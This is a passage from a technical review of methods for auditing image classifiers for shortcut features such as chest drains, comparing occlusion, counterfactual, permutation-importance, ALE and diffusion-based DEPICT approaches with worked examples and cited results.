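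The August method already blacks out everything outside the lungs before it blurs or shuffles the lungs, so testing the effect of the frame directly would have taken little extra work. The test would have compared the score for the blacked-out image with the score for the original, though with the usual problem that an unfamiliar black area can itself change the score.

Other evidence also indicates that a heatmap's position is a poor substitute for such a test. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) measured how strongly heatmaps concentrated on the chest for 303,768 decisions by each of two classifiers. For DenseNet-121's positive predictions at its training hospital, this concentration separated correct from incorrect predictions with an AUROC of 0.484, about the same as guessing. On images from Hanoi, the AUROC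 was 0.618. Adding the measure to an error detector based on the classifier's confidence never raised the detector's AUROC by more than 0.011. These results concern whether predictions were correct, and a classifier that uses a shortcut is often correct. Regardless, a heatmap centred on the chest could not rule out the drain shortcut.

### Changes taken from the classifier's own explanations

Inpainting adds a second neural network to the test, and that network's errors can affect the result. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by taking pixel values from images that the classifier classifies as diseased.

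The method starts with an image classified as healthy and finds the most similar image classified as diseased, for which a program called ReX has already produced a causal explanation. ReX covers many combinations of regions with a fixed value, usually zero, and checks which combinations preserve the classification. It then narrows the image down to a minimal set of pixels. An explanation is sufficient if the classification stays the same when everything else is covered. A sufficient explanation is complete if covering it changes the classification.

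Next, the method places a small rectangle on the healthy image and shifts the pixels inside it, step by step, towards values from the explanation. It stops when the classification changes. If the image becomes too different from the original before then, the method tries a larger rectangle.

Kelly and colleagues tested this on 560 brain MRI images and 277 skin images that existing classifiers had labelled negative. With complete explanations, the method changed the classification of 85% of the brain images and 67% of the skin images while keeping visual differences within set limits. Under tight limits, it did better than two generative methods and simply pasting in the whole explanation. Under looser limits, the alternatives succeeded more often on skin images, but they made much larger changes, and simple pasting sometimes replaced the entire lesion.

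These success rates measure how often a small change can flip a classification, not how much the classifier relies on any particular feature, and the team tested no known or planted shortcut. An auditor could adapt the method by confining the rectangle to the skin around a lesion. A flip would then show that the output can depend on pixels outside the lesion, but it wouldn't identify the feature they represent, because small shifts in pixel values can change a network's output without depicting anything a person would recognise. The plain-box problem also affects an earlier step, in which ReX finds its explanations by covering regions with a fixed value.

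### Features with no region to cover

The main limit of covering and pasting, as Nauta and colleagues point out, is that the feature must be easy to identify and separate from the rest of the image. A hospital tag meets this condition, but a chest drain meets it only partly, because removing the drain and filling in the area carelessly could also erase the edge of the collapsed lung.

Covering part of an X-ray can't isolate age, sex, body size or X-ray view. Age shows across the bones, heart and large vessels. Breast tissue may indicate sex, but it overlaps the lower lungs, so a box over it would also hide possible disease. Body size affects the brightness and noise of the whole image.

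The view in a chest X-ray, meaning the direction in which the X-rays pass through the patient, changes the apparent size of the heart and the position of the shoulder blades. The mix of views can differ sharply between hospitals. In Chapagai and colleagues' data, the X-rays passed from front to back in 84% of the Stanford images with a recorded view and in none of the images from Hanoi. Covering part of an image or pasting in an object cannot turn one view into the other, so the tester would have to generate a new image or alter the whole picture, for example with a diffusion model.

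## Permutation importance when inputs are correlated

An auditor can record features such as age, sex and X-ray view in a table, with a row for each image and a column for each feature. Permutation importance tests a model on such a table. The auditor shuffles one column, so that each row gets another row's value, and measures how much the model's performance falls. A shuffled age column contains the same ages, but they no longer help the model predict the label.

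Shuffling a column also breaks its connection to every other column, which makes the results hard to interpret when features are correlated. An auditor looking for the drain shortcut will run into this problem immediately. The problem is easiest to see in a model that reads the table directly, because an image generator may add correlations of its own.

### The procedure

Jabbour, Kondas and colleagues (2024), in *DEPICT*, set out the procedure for tables before they extend it to images. The auditor runs the model on the intact table and records its performance, *a*. The auditor then shuffles column *j*, leaves the labels and all other columns alone, runs the same model again and records the new performance, *a*ⱼ. The permutation importance of feature *j* is

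*a* − *a*ⱼ.

A single shuffle can give an unusual result by chance, so the auditor repeats the procedure and averages the results. Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, note that two common software packages use five shuffles by default, while the recommended number is 30 or more.

Leo Breiman introduced the measure in 2001 for random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees. For each tree, he shuffled one feature at a time in the cases left out of that tree's training data. Aaron Fisher, Cynthia Rudin and Francesca Dominici published versions for any kind of model in 2019. The procedure requires no retraining, so an auditor can apply it to a purchased model.

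### Three models and one drain

Suppose a table describes 1,000 chest X-rays in two yes-or-no columns. D records whether the X-ray shows the sign of a collapsed lung, and T records whether it shows a drain. Each is present in half of the X-rays, and they agree in 90%:

| | Drain | No drain |
|---|---|---|
| Disease sign | 450 | 50 |
| No disease sign | 50 | 450 |

The label always equals D, the disease sign, so a perfect model would use D and ignore T, the drain. Model A predicts disease whenever there is a drain. Model B predicts disease whenever the disease sign is present. Model C predicts disease only if both are present.

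| Model | Baseline accuracy | Fall after shuffling T | Fall after shuffling D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (drain only) | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0 |
| B (disease sign only) | 1.00 | 0 | 0.50 |
| C (both required) | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

After the auditor shuffles T, half of the diseased X-rays and half of the healthy ones have a drain in the table. Model A is now right half the time. Model C misses 250 of the 500 diseased cases, compared with 50 before. Shuffling D makes Model C miss 275 diseased cases and raise 25 false alarms. The results correctly show that A uses only the drain, B uses only the disease sign and C uses both.

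The size of the fall in accuracy also depends on the test set. If D and T agreed in only 70% of the X-rays, Model A's accuracy would start at 0.70, and shuffling T would lower it by 0.20. If drains were equally common with and without the disease, as in Weng and colleagues' balanced test set, shuffling T would not lower accuracy, even though Model A would still use only the drain.

### Extrapolation

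D and T disagree in 100 of the 1,000 X-rays before the shuffle and in about 500 afterwards. About half of the model's predictions now concern combinations that made up a tenth of the original data. This is extrapolation, which means predicting on feature combinations that the training data scarcely contained. Some combinations may be impossible. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) includes retired children among its examples.

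Borgonovo and colleagues use the Boston Housing data, which has 13 features and 506 entries, to show how badly extrapolation can distort permutation importance. They trained a linear regression that also included products of pairs of features. Shuffling ZN, the share of land zoned for large plots, gave it an importance (the rise in squared error) of about 220. This is implausibly large, because predicting each price by copying that of a randomly chosen entry would give an average squared error of only about 169, twice the variance of the prices. Some predictions on the shuffled data must have been far outside the range of real prices. When the team restricted the shuffling to realistic combinations of features, the importance of ZN fell to 0.72, and two other features ranked highest. Extrapolation had less effect on a neural network and a random forest trained on the same data.

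In a shortcut audit, though, the auditor may want to test an unusual combination, such as an untreated pneumothorax, where the disease sign appears without a drain. It makes sense to report results for each combination separately and to discard only impossible combinations, such as a large collapse in a patient recorded as having none.

### Shuffling only among similar cases

Conditional permutation avoids most unfamiliar combinations by shuffling a feature only among cases that are alike in the other features. In the example, the auditor shuffles T separately within the 500 X-rays with the disease sign and within the 500 without it.

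Among the X-rays with the disease sign, the number with a drain stays at 450 after the shuffle, but about 45 lose their drain and 45 others gain one. About 45 also lose a drain and 45 gain one among the X-rays without the disease sign, so T changes in about 180 X-rays altogether. D and T still disagree in 100 X-rays.

Model A is therefore still right on 900 X-rays and wrong on 100, so its accuracy doesn't fall even though it uses only T. But 18% of its predictions flip as the errors move from some patients to others, compared with 50% under free shuffling.

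| Model | Fall in accuracy, T shuffled among equal D | Predictions that flip, T shuffled among equal D | Predictions that flip, T shuffled freely | Flips among rows where T changed, either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 18% | 50% | 100% |
| B | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| C | 0 | 9% | 25% | 50% |

An auditor who looked only at conditional importance would find no difference between the three models and would pass Model A, even though it detects only drains.

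The zeros are a general result. *Conditional Feature Importance revisited* (Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion, 2026) considers a feature that adds no information about the label once the other features are known. It proves that the feature's conditional importance approaches zero for any continuous model, even one that depends heavily on the feature, provided that the performance measure is bounded and continuous and the method draws the new values from the right distribution.

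Reyero Lobo and colleagues consider this an advantage because they want to find out which variables carry information about an outcome, such as which genes help to predict a disease. For that purpose, a feature that merely duplicates others should score zero. Conditional permutation measures a feature's unique information, which is the information about the label that the other features don't provide. But a shortcut feature may have none. In the example, the drain gives the model no information about the label beyond what the disease sign already provides.

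Conditional permutation can also understate the importance of a legitimate feature. Shuffling D among X-rays with equal T lowers Model B's accuracy by 0.18, compared with 0.50 under free shuffling, because T limits how much D can change.

Zhu and Apley derive the same effect for a model that adds three features with weights β₁, β₂ and β₃. The features have a variance of 1, and the correlation between the first two is ρ. Measured by squared error, the importance of the first feature is

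2β₁² under free shuffling, and

2β₁²(1 − ρ²) under conditional shuffling.

A feature with a weight of 1 and a correlation of 0.9 with another input has an importance of 2 under free shuffling and 0.38 under conditional shuffling. An independent feature with half the weight has an importance of 0.50 under both, so conditional shuffling ranks the independent feature higher, even though the correlated one affects the output twice as much.

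Prediction change can detect reliance that accuracy misses, but under conditional shuffling it also shrinks as the correlation grows. If D and T agreed in 99% of the X-rays, a conditional shuffle would change T in only about 2%, so at most about 2% of Model A's predictions could flip. An auditor can correct for this by counting flips only among the rows where T changed, as in the last column of the table. Each model's result is then the same under free and conditional shuffling. If D and T always agreed, a conditional shuffle would leave the auditor no changed rows to count.

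### When a model uses only one of two correlated features

Jabbour and colleagues accept that when features are strongly correlated, permutation importance can be misleading about which ones are related to the label. But they argue that it still reliably shows which features a model uses, so if a model relies on only one of two highly correlated features, permutation importance will identify the right one.

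For a model that follows a fixed rule exactly, they are right. Free shuffling identifies the drain for Model A and the disease sign for Model B, and would do so even if D and T agreed in every X-ray.

Trained networks are a harder case, because the training data may not determine what they do when the features disagree. Suppose D and T agree in every training case. Four rules then fit the data perfectly: follow the drain, follow the disease sign, require both, or accept either. If the auditor tests on similar data, the drain will have an importance of 0.50 under the first rule and 0 under the second, and both features will have an importance of 0.25 under the other two. Each result describes its rule correctly, but a retrained network might follow a different rule, since all four fit the data equally well.

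Zhu and Apley used simulations to show how large these differences can be. They trained 100 neural networks, each on a new sample of 200 cases with two almost equal features (a correlation of about 0.97). The true rule was *x*₁ + *x*₂², in which the two features matter about equally. All the networks were accurate on data like their training data.

| Measure | Importance of *x*₁, mean (standard deviation) | Importance of *x*₂, mean (standard deviation) | Network with the largest gap |
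|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | 0.474 (0.130) | 0.513 (0.187) | 0.201 and 0.930 |
| Accumulated local effects | 0.289 (0.034) | 0.308 (0.031) | 0.202 and 0.379 |

Accumulated local effects is a measure that changes a feature in small steps, so it stays close to the data. The values in the table are square roots. Permutation importance is larger partly because of how it is defined, so only the variation is comparable. Permutation importance was about right on average, but for one network it made *x*₂ look more than four times as important as *x*₁.

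Zhu and Apley think extrapolation is the likely cause. This doesn't strictly refute the claim by Jabbour and colleagues, because their network may respond much more strongly to *x*₂ when the two features no longer vary together. But training did little to constrain its response to such inputs, so the result is weak evidence that the network learned a shortcut.

Permutation importance for correlated inputs also depends on the type of model. Zhu and Apley trained three kinds of model on 10,000 cases in which *x*₂ and *x*₃ had a correlation of 0.9 and *x*₂ had the larger total effect. Permutation importance ranked the two correctly for a neural network (2.32 and 1.58) and for boosted trees (2.04 and 1.77), but reversed them for a random forest (1.87 and 2.01). All three models predicted about equally well on data like their training data, but the tree-based models, especially the forest, did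 worse than the network on unfamiliar combinations of inputs.

Borgonovo and colleagues found a similar pattern with 2,000 cases and ten features, two of which had a correlation of 0.9. Those two and three uncorrelated features all had the same weight in the true rule. For a linear model and a neural network, free shuffling gave the correlated pair about the importance they would have had without the correlation, but for a random forest it gave them more.

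Borgonovo and colleagues count all of these results as errors because they treat a feature's unique information as its true importance. By that standard, the importance of each correlated feature should fall from 0.167 to 0.033, which is below the 0.044 of a feature with half the weight. For an auditor who wants to know what a model relies on, the results for the linear model and the neural network were about right.

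The claim by Jabbour and colleagues therefore seems fairly safe for smooth models trained on plenty of data, and less safe for small samples or tree-based models. Image classifiers are far more complex than the networks in these simulations, so they may not extrapolate as well. One check is to look at real cases in which the two features disagree. In the example, Model A is wrong on all 100 of these X-rays, Model B on none and Model C on 50. The patients may differ in other ways, but all the feature combinations are real.

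### Making conditional shuffling work

Carolin Strobl and colleagues proposed conditional permutation for random forests in 2008. As Zhu and Apley describe it, the method selects the features strongly correlated with the tested feature, groups the cases by the values at which the trees split those correlated features, and shuffles the tested feature only within each group.

The groups become too small when there are many features. Ten yes-or-no concepts have 1,024 possible combinations, and twenty have more than a million. In a test set of a few thousand X-rays, many cases would have no match to swap values with. Wider groups solve that problem but allow unfamiliar combinations again. Computing time is another limit. *TRIP* (Foote and Krizanc, 2025) reports that the method has worked well on datasets of up to 500 cases but becomes impractical as the number of cases grows.

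Another approach avoids groups by predicting the feature from the other features, shuffling the prediction errors among the cases, and adding them back to the predictions. Reyero Lobo and colleagues prove that, as the amount of data grows, the resulting values approach the feature's correct distribution given the other features, if the errors are independent of those features and the predictions become accurate.

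The chest drain feature doesn't meet the condition of independent errors. In the example, the best prediction of the drain value T is 0.9 for an X-ray with the disease sign and 0.1 for one without it. An X-ray with a drain but no disease sign has an error of 0.9. If an X-ray with the disease sign receives that error, its new drain value is 1.8, which is meaningless for a feature that can only be 0 or 1.

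Borgonovo and colleagues deal with impossible values by using ranks to convert each feature to a normal distribution. They shuffle the errors on that scale and convert the results back, so that every new value lies within the range of the original data. They prove that the altered data keep the original distribution if the features depend on one another as variables in a multivariate normal distribution do (a Gaussian copula).

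They also combine the same conversion with knockoffs, artificial copies of the features. A knockoff keeps the original's relationships with the other features but has no information of its own about the label. In the simulation with ten features, both methods gave values close to the expected 0.033 for the linear model and the neural network, and the values varied more for the random forest.

On the housing data, the importance of ZN in the linear regression was 0.72 with shuffled errors and 54 with knockoffs. Under the team's assumptions, the two methods estimate the same quantity, so either at least one figure is far off or the assumptions don't hold. Even if both methods worked perfectly, they would measure only the information unique to each feature and could miss Model A's reliance on the drain.

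### Shuffling correlated features together

An auditor can also shuffle D and T as a pair, so that each X-ray gets both values from one other X-ray. D and T then still disagree in only 10% of the rows, and the shuffle creates no unfamiliar combinations of the two. Accuracy falls to 0.50 for all three models, a loss of 0.40 for Model A, 0.50 for Model B and 0.45 for Model C.

These losses show that each model relies on at least one feature in the pair, but not which. Model B has the largest loss even though it uses only the disease sign. Grouping is more useful when every feature in the group would be a shortcut, as with drains, catheters and wires, because a large loss is then a concern whichever of them the classifier used. Permuting the group can still create unfamiliar combinations with features outside it, such as a full set of intensive-care devices on a patient with no disease.

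### Testing whether extrapolation occurred

Foote and Krizanc's TRIP method tests whether shuffling a feature has made a random forest extrapolate. Each tree in the forest sends a case to a leaf, a small group of training cases, and bases its prediction on that group. The group is relevant evidence if the case resembles the training cases in it, so TRIP measures the average distance between a shuffled case and the training cases in its leaves.

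Shuffling any feature increases this distance somewhat, so Foote and Krizanc add a column of random numbers before training the forest. Because this column is independent of everything else, shuffling it shows what distance to expect without correlations. They compare the distances for each real feature with those for the random column, case by case. The resulting p-value is the probability of a difference at least this extreme if both shuffles caused the same amount of extrapolation.

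In simulations with 500 cases and eight features, two of which had a correlation of 0.75, the p-values for those two were between 0.0001 and 0.0002. The median p-values for the independent features were well above 0.5. The test also detected the complete dependence between the sine and cosine of the same random angle, which are uncorrelated. It was less sensitive to weak correlations. For three features with correlations of 0.25, the middle half of the p-values ran from roughly 0.3 to 0.7, and free shuffling inflated their importance only slightly.

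With many features, distances become too similar to be informative, and the test starts to miss dependent features. Foote and Krizanc found this in datasets of 50 to 150 cases as they raised the number of features from 10 to 250. They suggest combining the features into a few summary variables before testing.

An auditor can't apply TRIP directly to an image classifier because it has no leaves, and adding a random column means retraining the model. The auditor can still use the idea by counting how often each combination of concepts occurs before and after the shuffle. In the example, the rise in disagreement from 10% to 50% is a clear warning.

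### Accumulated local effects

Accumulated local effects, or ALE, avoids large jumps by changing a feature in small steps. To measure the effect of age, for instance, the auditor divides the patients into narrow age bands. For every patient aged 60 to 65, the auditor computes the model's output once with the age set to 60 and once with it set to 65, leaving the other features alone. The average difference is the local effect for that band. Adding up the local effects from the youngest band to the oldest gives a curve:

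ALEⱼ(*x*) = Σₖ average[*f*(*z*ₖ, other features) − *f*(*z*ₖ₋₁, other features)].

Here *z*ₖ₋₁ and *z*ₖ are the limits of band *k*, each average covers the cases in that band, and the sum runs up to the band that contains *x*. The variance of the curve across the patients measures the feature's importance.

Averaging can hide interactions. If a model's score rises with age for men and falls for women, the average effect may be near zero. Zhu and Apley therefore also join the effects of individual cases into many separate curves and measure the variance across all of them. In the linear example, both versions give β₁² regardless of the correlation. For the random forest on which permutation importance ranked *x*₂ and *x*₃ in the wrong order, the version with separate curves ranked them correctly, at 1.65 and 1.24. It took 2 to 3 seconds per feature on a laptop, compared with 10 seconds to a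 minute for permutation importance with 50 shuffles.

Borgonovo and colleagues built two other indices from the same small steps. One gave the correlated pair in their simulation the same importance as uncorrelated features of equal weight, which is correct as a measure of how much the model relies on them. The other ranked the features incorrectly, and the team reports that extrapolation still affected it.

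ALE improves on free shuffling for age, but it doesn't prevent extrapolation for a drain. A yes-or-no feature has only one possible step, and under Zhu and Apley's rule for categories, that step covers every case. ALE then amounts to an ordinary perturbation test, in which the auditor computes each model's output for all 1,000 X-rays with T set to 0 and again with T set to 1. D and T disagree in half of these evaluations, as they do after free shuffling. The average change in output is 1 for Model A, 0 for Model B and 0.5 for Model C, which matches the share of changed rows that flip.

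### Which measure to use

| Question | Measure | Result in the example (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|
| Does the output depend on the drain? | Share of predictions that flip among rows where T changed | 100%, 0%, 50% |
| How much accuracy would the model lose if drains no longer accompanied the disease? | Permutation importance, free shuffling | 0.40, 0, 0.20 |
| Does the drain add information about the label that the disease sign lacks? | Conditional permutation, including shuffled errors after a Gaussian transformation, or knockoffs | 0, 0, 0 |
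| Does the model rely on the drain, the disease sign or both? | Shuffling the two columns together | 0.40, 0.50, 0.45 |
| Did the shuffle create unfamiliar combinations? | Frequency of each combination before and after; TRIP for a random forest | Disagreement rises from 10% to 50% |
| How does the output change across a range, such as age? | Accumulated local effects | Does not apply to yes-or-no features |

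## Regenerating a test set from shuffled descriptions

Permutation importance needs features in columns, but an image classifier takes pixels. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) describes a method that gets around this by treating each 16 × 16 square of pixels as a feature. The method divides every image into 196 squares and swaps the contents of one square among the images in a batch. The fall in performance shows how much the classifier relies on that position. It doesn't show how much the classifier relies on a concept such as a chest drain, which crosses different squares in different patients. Swapping one square would cut a piece out of one drain and leave a stray bit of tube in another image.

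Concepts are easier to shuffle in text than in images. If every image has a caption listing its concepts, moving "chair" from one caption to another is as simple as moving a number in a table. DEPICT, a method by Jabbour and colleagues, shuffles a concept across the captions and then uses a diffusion model to generate new test images from them.

### The procedure

The auditor needs a labelled test set, a list of the concepts in each image, and a diffusion model trained on images paired with captions that list concepts in the same way. For everyday photographs, Jabbour and colleagues used captions such as "2 person, 1 couch".

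1. Write a caption for each test image that lists its concepts.
2. Generate an image from each caption, run the target classifier on the generated images, and compute the AUROC against the original labels. This is the baseline, *a*′.
3. Shuffle one concept, *j*, across the captions. Leave the labels and all the other concepts in place.
4. Generate a new image from each altered caption and compute the AUROC again. This is *a*ⱼ.
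5. Record the fall, *a*′ − *a*ⱼ.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 with new shuffles and average the falls. Do the same for every other concept, then rank the concepts by their average fall.

Like covering and pasting, the method needs only the classifier's outputs. Because it shuffles without restriction, it creates unfamiliar combinations of concepts, which both the generator and the classifier have to handle.

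### Why the baseline is a regenerated set

A regenerated image differs from the original in everything that the caption leaves out, so the classifier may do worse on it even if nothing has been shuffled. One of the classifiers in the study, which recognises shopping and dining scenes, had an AUROC of 0.89 on real photographs and 0.78 on images regenerated from the unshuffled captions. If an auditor compared the shuffled images with the real photographs, a concept that this classifier ignores would appear to have an importance of 0.11, but its importance is about 0 when the shuffled images are compared with those regenerated from unshuffled captions.

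The extra 0.11 applies to every concept, so it doesn't change the ranking. But an auditor with only one suspected concept has no ranking and needs to know whether the fall differs from zero.

The regenerated baseline does not correct for concepts that the generator renders badly. If the generator never produces a recognisable laptop, shuffling "laptop" changes nothing visible, and the concept will get an importance of zero even if the classifier depends on it. A low baseline also leaves the AUROC less room to fall. It can drop by 0.39 from 0.89 before it reaches chance, but by only 0.28 from 0.78.

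### Three assumptions and their tests

DEPICT assumes that the relevant concepts can be shuffled in the captions, that the classifier classifies generated images about as well as real ones, and that a shuffle changes only the intended concept. Jabbour and colleagues test these assumptions mainly with a concept classifier.

To check that a shuffle has changed the images, the auditor runs the concept classifier on the new images and compares its output with the original concept labels. After the auditor shuffles "couch", the classifier's AUROC for couches should fall to about 0.5. If it stays at 0.9, the word has had little effect on the generated images.

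To test generation, the auditor compares the target classifier's AUROC on the real images with its AUROC on the regenerated baseline. The auditor then makes the same comparison for each concept, using the concept classifier, to find which concepts the generator draws poorly.

The result can depend heavily on the generator. *CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections* (Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues, 2026) tested one chest X-ray classifier on images from three generators, with each generated test set matched to the real one in size and demographic mix. The classifier's AUROC, averaged over eight findings, differed from its AUROC on real images by 0.010 with the best generator and by 0.059 and 0.066 with the others. But the share of diseased patients whom it classified as having no finding differed by 0.097, 0.235 and 0.284. A classifier can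 rank generated images roughly correctly even when its scores shift across the decision threshold. An auditor who wants to count flipped predictions should therefore compare the classifier's scores on real and generated images as well as its AUROC.

To test whether a shuffle changes only one concept, the auditor compares the concept classifier's AUROC for each of the other concepts before and after the shuffle. These values should stay the same.

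General-purpose generators can easily fail this test. In *Is What You Ask For What You Get?*, Abdel Magid, Pan and colleagues (2024) asked Stable Diffusion 2.1 for photographs of people jogging, sprinting or running. About 60% of the images for "jogging" contained a woman, while about 80% of those for "running" contained a man. Shuffling these two words across captions would also shuffle gender in the generated images, so a classifier that responds only to gender would appear to rely on the type of exercise.

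The earlier table of 1,000 X-rays shows how large such an error can be. Suppose the generator has learned from images in which drains usually accompany a collapsed lung, so it adds a collapse to half of the images whose captions list a drain and no collapse. The shuffle increases the number of such captions from 50 to about 250. Model B, which looks only for the collapse, raises 25 false alarms on the baseline images and about 125 on the shuffled ones. This increase gives the drain an importance of 0.10, even though the model ignores drains. The concept classifier would reveal the problem, because it would find a collapse in the same 125 images.

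It can do so only for concepts on its list. *Interpretable Generative Models through Post-hoc Concept Bottlenecks* (2025) gives the example of an edit that makes a face smile but also changes the hair colour. An automated check can't easily catch the hair change if hair colour is not among the known concepts.

### Coloured shapes with known weights

Jabbour and colleagues first tested DEPICT on artificial images for which they knew the right answer. Each image could contain a circle and a rectangle in each of three colors, red, green and blue. Each of these six shapes appeared independently with probability one half, at a random position where it didn't overlap another shape.

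The team created 100 classification tasks. For each task, they drew a weight between 0 and 1 for each of six shapes, added up the weights of the shapes in each image, and labelled the image positive if the total was above the median. The target classifiers were concept bottleneck models, which predict the concepts in an image and then compute the output from those predictions alone. The output was the sum of the six shape predictions, each multiplied by that shape's weight, so the team knew exactly how much each shape mattered.

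They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on captioned images of shapes, shuffled each shape 500 times and averaged the resulting drops in AUROC. Across the 100 models, these drops had a correlation of 0.92 with the true weights (scaled by how much each shape prediction varied). The correlation was 0.73 for LIME and 0.08 for Grad-CAM, two common heatmap methods.

The team also shuffled the shape predictions inside each model, using the real images. This skips the generator, so it gives the result DEPICT would produce with perfectly generated images. DEPICT's correlation with this result was 0.98. Most of the gap between 0.92 and 1 therefore seems to come from permutation importance itself, since a fall in AUROC is not strictly proportional to a weight.

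The generated images were good enough for this purpose, although not as good as the main text of the paper suggests. According to the main text, AUROC differed by at most 0.12 between real and generated images and was always above 0.88, for both the target models and the concept classifier. But in the supplement, the target models' median AUROC was 0.99 on real images and 0.91 on generated ones, and the lower quartile on generated images was 0.84, so about a quarter of the models scored no higher than that. The rankings were still accurate, which suggests that DEPICT can tolerate a moderate loss of performance on a task this simple, where the captions listed everything in the images and no shape was correlated with another.

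### How heatmaps became rankings

LIME divides an image into segments, hides many random combinations of them and records the classifier's score each time. It then fits a linear model that predicts the score from which segments are visible, and the segments with the largest weights form the explanation. Grad-CAM instead takes the maps that a late layer of the network produces, weights each map by how strongly the class score responds to it, and adds them into a coarse heatmap.

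Both methods explain one image at a time and mark regions rather than concepts. To obtain a ranking, Jabbour and colleagues turned each explanation into a mask, using five segments for LIME and every pixel with a value above zero for Grad-CAM. They then compared the mask with the outline of each object in the image using intersection over union, which is the area the two share divided by the total area they cover together. They ranked objects by their average intersection over union across the test set.

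This conversion puts small objects at a disadvantage. Suppose the mask covers 40% of a photograph. A cup that fills 1% of the photograph and lies entirely inside the mask scores 1/40, or 0.025. A bed that fills 40% and lies half inside the mask scores 20/60, or 0.33. The bed would rank far above the cup even if the classifier used only the cup. Counting every non-zero pixel worsens the problem because it makes the Grad-CAM masks as large as possible.

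A heatmap also cannot mark a missing object, such as the red circle whose absence lowers the score in the shapes task. A low correlation for Grad-CAM therefore reflects the use of overlap to rank concepts as much as Grad-CAM itself. The comparison is still relevant to an auditor who hopes to learn what a classifier relies on by noting which objects the heatmap highlights.

### Everyday photographs

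The second set of experiments used COCO, a public collection of photographs with labelled objects. Jabbour and colleagues chose 15 kinds of object as concepts, including people, chairs, beds, ovens and books. A separate network supplied the scene labels. The target classifiers were again concept bottleneck models, but this time the team trained the final weights instead of choosing them.

They built 15 classifiers to recognise a home or hotel. For each one, they selected training images so that the label always coincided with one particular object, such as a television. They planted these shortcuts so that they would know which feature a detection method should find. They also trained six ordinary scene classifiers on the whole training set, without planting any shortcuts.

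| Target classifiers | Shuffles per concept | DEPICT | LIME | Grad-CAM | DEPICT against shuffling inside the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 for shapes | 500 | 0.92 (0.90 to 0.93) | 0.73 (0.68 to 0.76) | 0.08 (0.00 to 0.16) | 0.98 |
| 15 with a planted object | 25 | 0.73 (0.59 to 0.83) | 0.15 (−0.02 to 0.30) | −0.10 (−0.23 to 0.03) | 0.90 |
| 6 ordinary scene classifiers | 25 | 0.35 (−0.05 to 0.66) | 0.27 (0.01 to 0.52) | 0.15 (−0.21 to 0.50) | 0.49 |

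The three columns for DEPICT, LIME and Grad-CAM give the correlation with the model's weights and its 95% confidence interval.

DEPICT identified the planted object in all 15 classifiers. The team also trained versions without a bottleneck, which are closer to the classifiers hospitals use. These versions have no weights to compare DEPICT's results with, but in three selected at random, the planted object again scored well above the other objects.

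The results for the ordinary classifiers are much weaker. DEPICT's interval runs from no relationship to a fairly strong one, and it contains all of LIME's interval. These results are not good evidence that DEPICT ranks concepts better than LIME does.

Three of the six classifiers also failed the test of generation, for which the team used a limit of 0.10 in these experiments:

| Scene | AUROC, real | AUROC, generated | Fall | Share of the margin above chance lost |
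|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transportation | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.13 | 33% |
| Shopping and dining | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.11 | 28% |
| Sports and leisure | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.11 | 34% |
| Home or hotel | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.09 | 24% |
| Cultural | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.08 | 33% |
| Workplace | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.05 | 21% |

The limit is somewhat arbitrary. If the team had allowed a fall of 0.12, as it did for the shapes, only the transportation classifier would have failed. A fixed limit is also lenient towards weak classifiers. The cultural scenes classifier passed with a fall of 0.08, but that was a third of its margin above chance, the same share that the transportation classifier lost. Auditors should probably look at both the absolute fall and the share of the margin lost.

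### Shortcuts that nobody planted

The generator drew the objects well enough in the ordinary scenes, since the concept classifier's AUROC fell by at most 0.03 for any object. Shuffling one object left the others largely unchanged for all six classifiers.

The captions may be the cause, because they list objects but not the scene. "2 person, 1 chair" fits an office, a café or a railway carriage, and the generator may draw any of these, while the label still comes from the original photograph. For a classifier with a planted object, the label correlates with something in the caption, so the regenerated image keeps the evidence the classifier needs. An ordinary scene classifier may use much that the caption omits. The bottleneck should limit it to the 15 concepts, but its prediction for "chair" is graded and could well differ between an office chair and a café chair.

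A planted object also makes the ranking easier. If one concept matters far more than the other 14, a method can reach a high correlation by finding that concept and assigning values near zero to the rest. The correlation of 0.73 is therefore weak evidence that DEPICT can rank several moderately important concepts.

If a classifier depends heavily on one feature, as classifiers for a collapsed lung can depend on the drain, DEPICT has a good chance of detecting it, provided that the captions include the feature and the checks succeed. A large fall in performance when that feature is shuffled is then good evidence of reliance. If the classifier combines many features, small differences between the falls for each feature mean little, and the auditor may miss a shortcut of moderate strength. The generated images may well fail the generation test, in which case the auditor learns nothing about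 the classifier's shortcuts and needs a better generator, fuller captions or another method.

### What the captions leave out

An auditor can't shuffle a concept that the captions don't mention. If no caption records the hospital tag in the corner of an X-ray, the generator may draw tags at random or when something else in the caption makes them likely. In either case, the auditor can't measure the tag's importance separately.

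The test of generation offers some protection against unlisted features, because a classifier that depends on one should do worse when the generator fails to reproduce it. Jabbour and colleagues go further, arguing that if a classifier still does well on generated images in which some concept is badly drawn, it cannot be relying on that concept. But with a limit of 0.10, a classifier whose AUROC falls by 0.08 when it loses a feature would still pass. A classifier that can use either of two features could also lose one and do almost as well as before.

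Longer captions leave out fewer features but may contradict the shuffled value. In their chest X-ray study, Jabbour and colleagues put the patient's age group, sex and body mass index in front of the full radiology report, because the report helps the generator make realistic images. If shuffling changes a patient's age group to young but the report still mentions an 82-year-old, the image may keep signs of old age, and the fall in AUROC will then understate the classifier's reliance on age. Deleting the age from the report would help, but a description of worn joints or brittle bones also suggests an old patient.

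In the study by Ibrahim and colleagues, the generator that came closest to the real results has a separate input for age, sex and race. This keeps the shuffled values apart from the clinical text, but it can't remove a contradiction within that text. The separate input also didn't clearly improve control over the attributes. A classifier recognised the requested race in 95% of this generator's images, compared with 98% and 97% for two generators that take these attributes from the prompt, a difference that could be due to chance.

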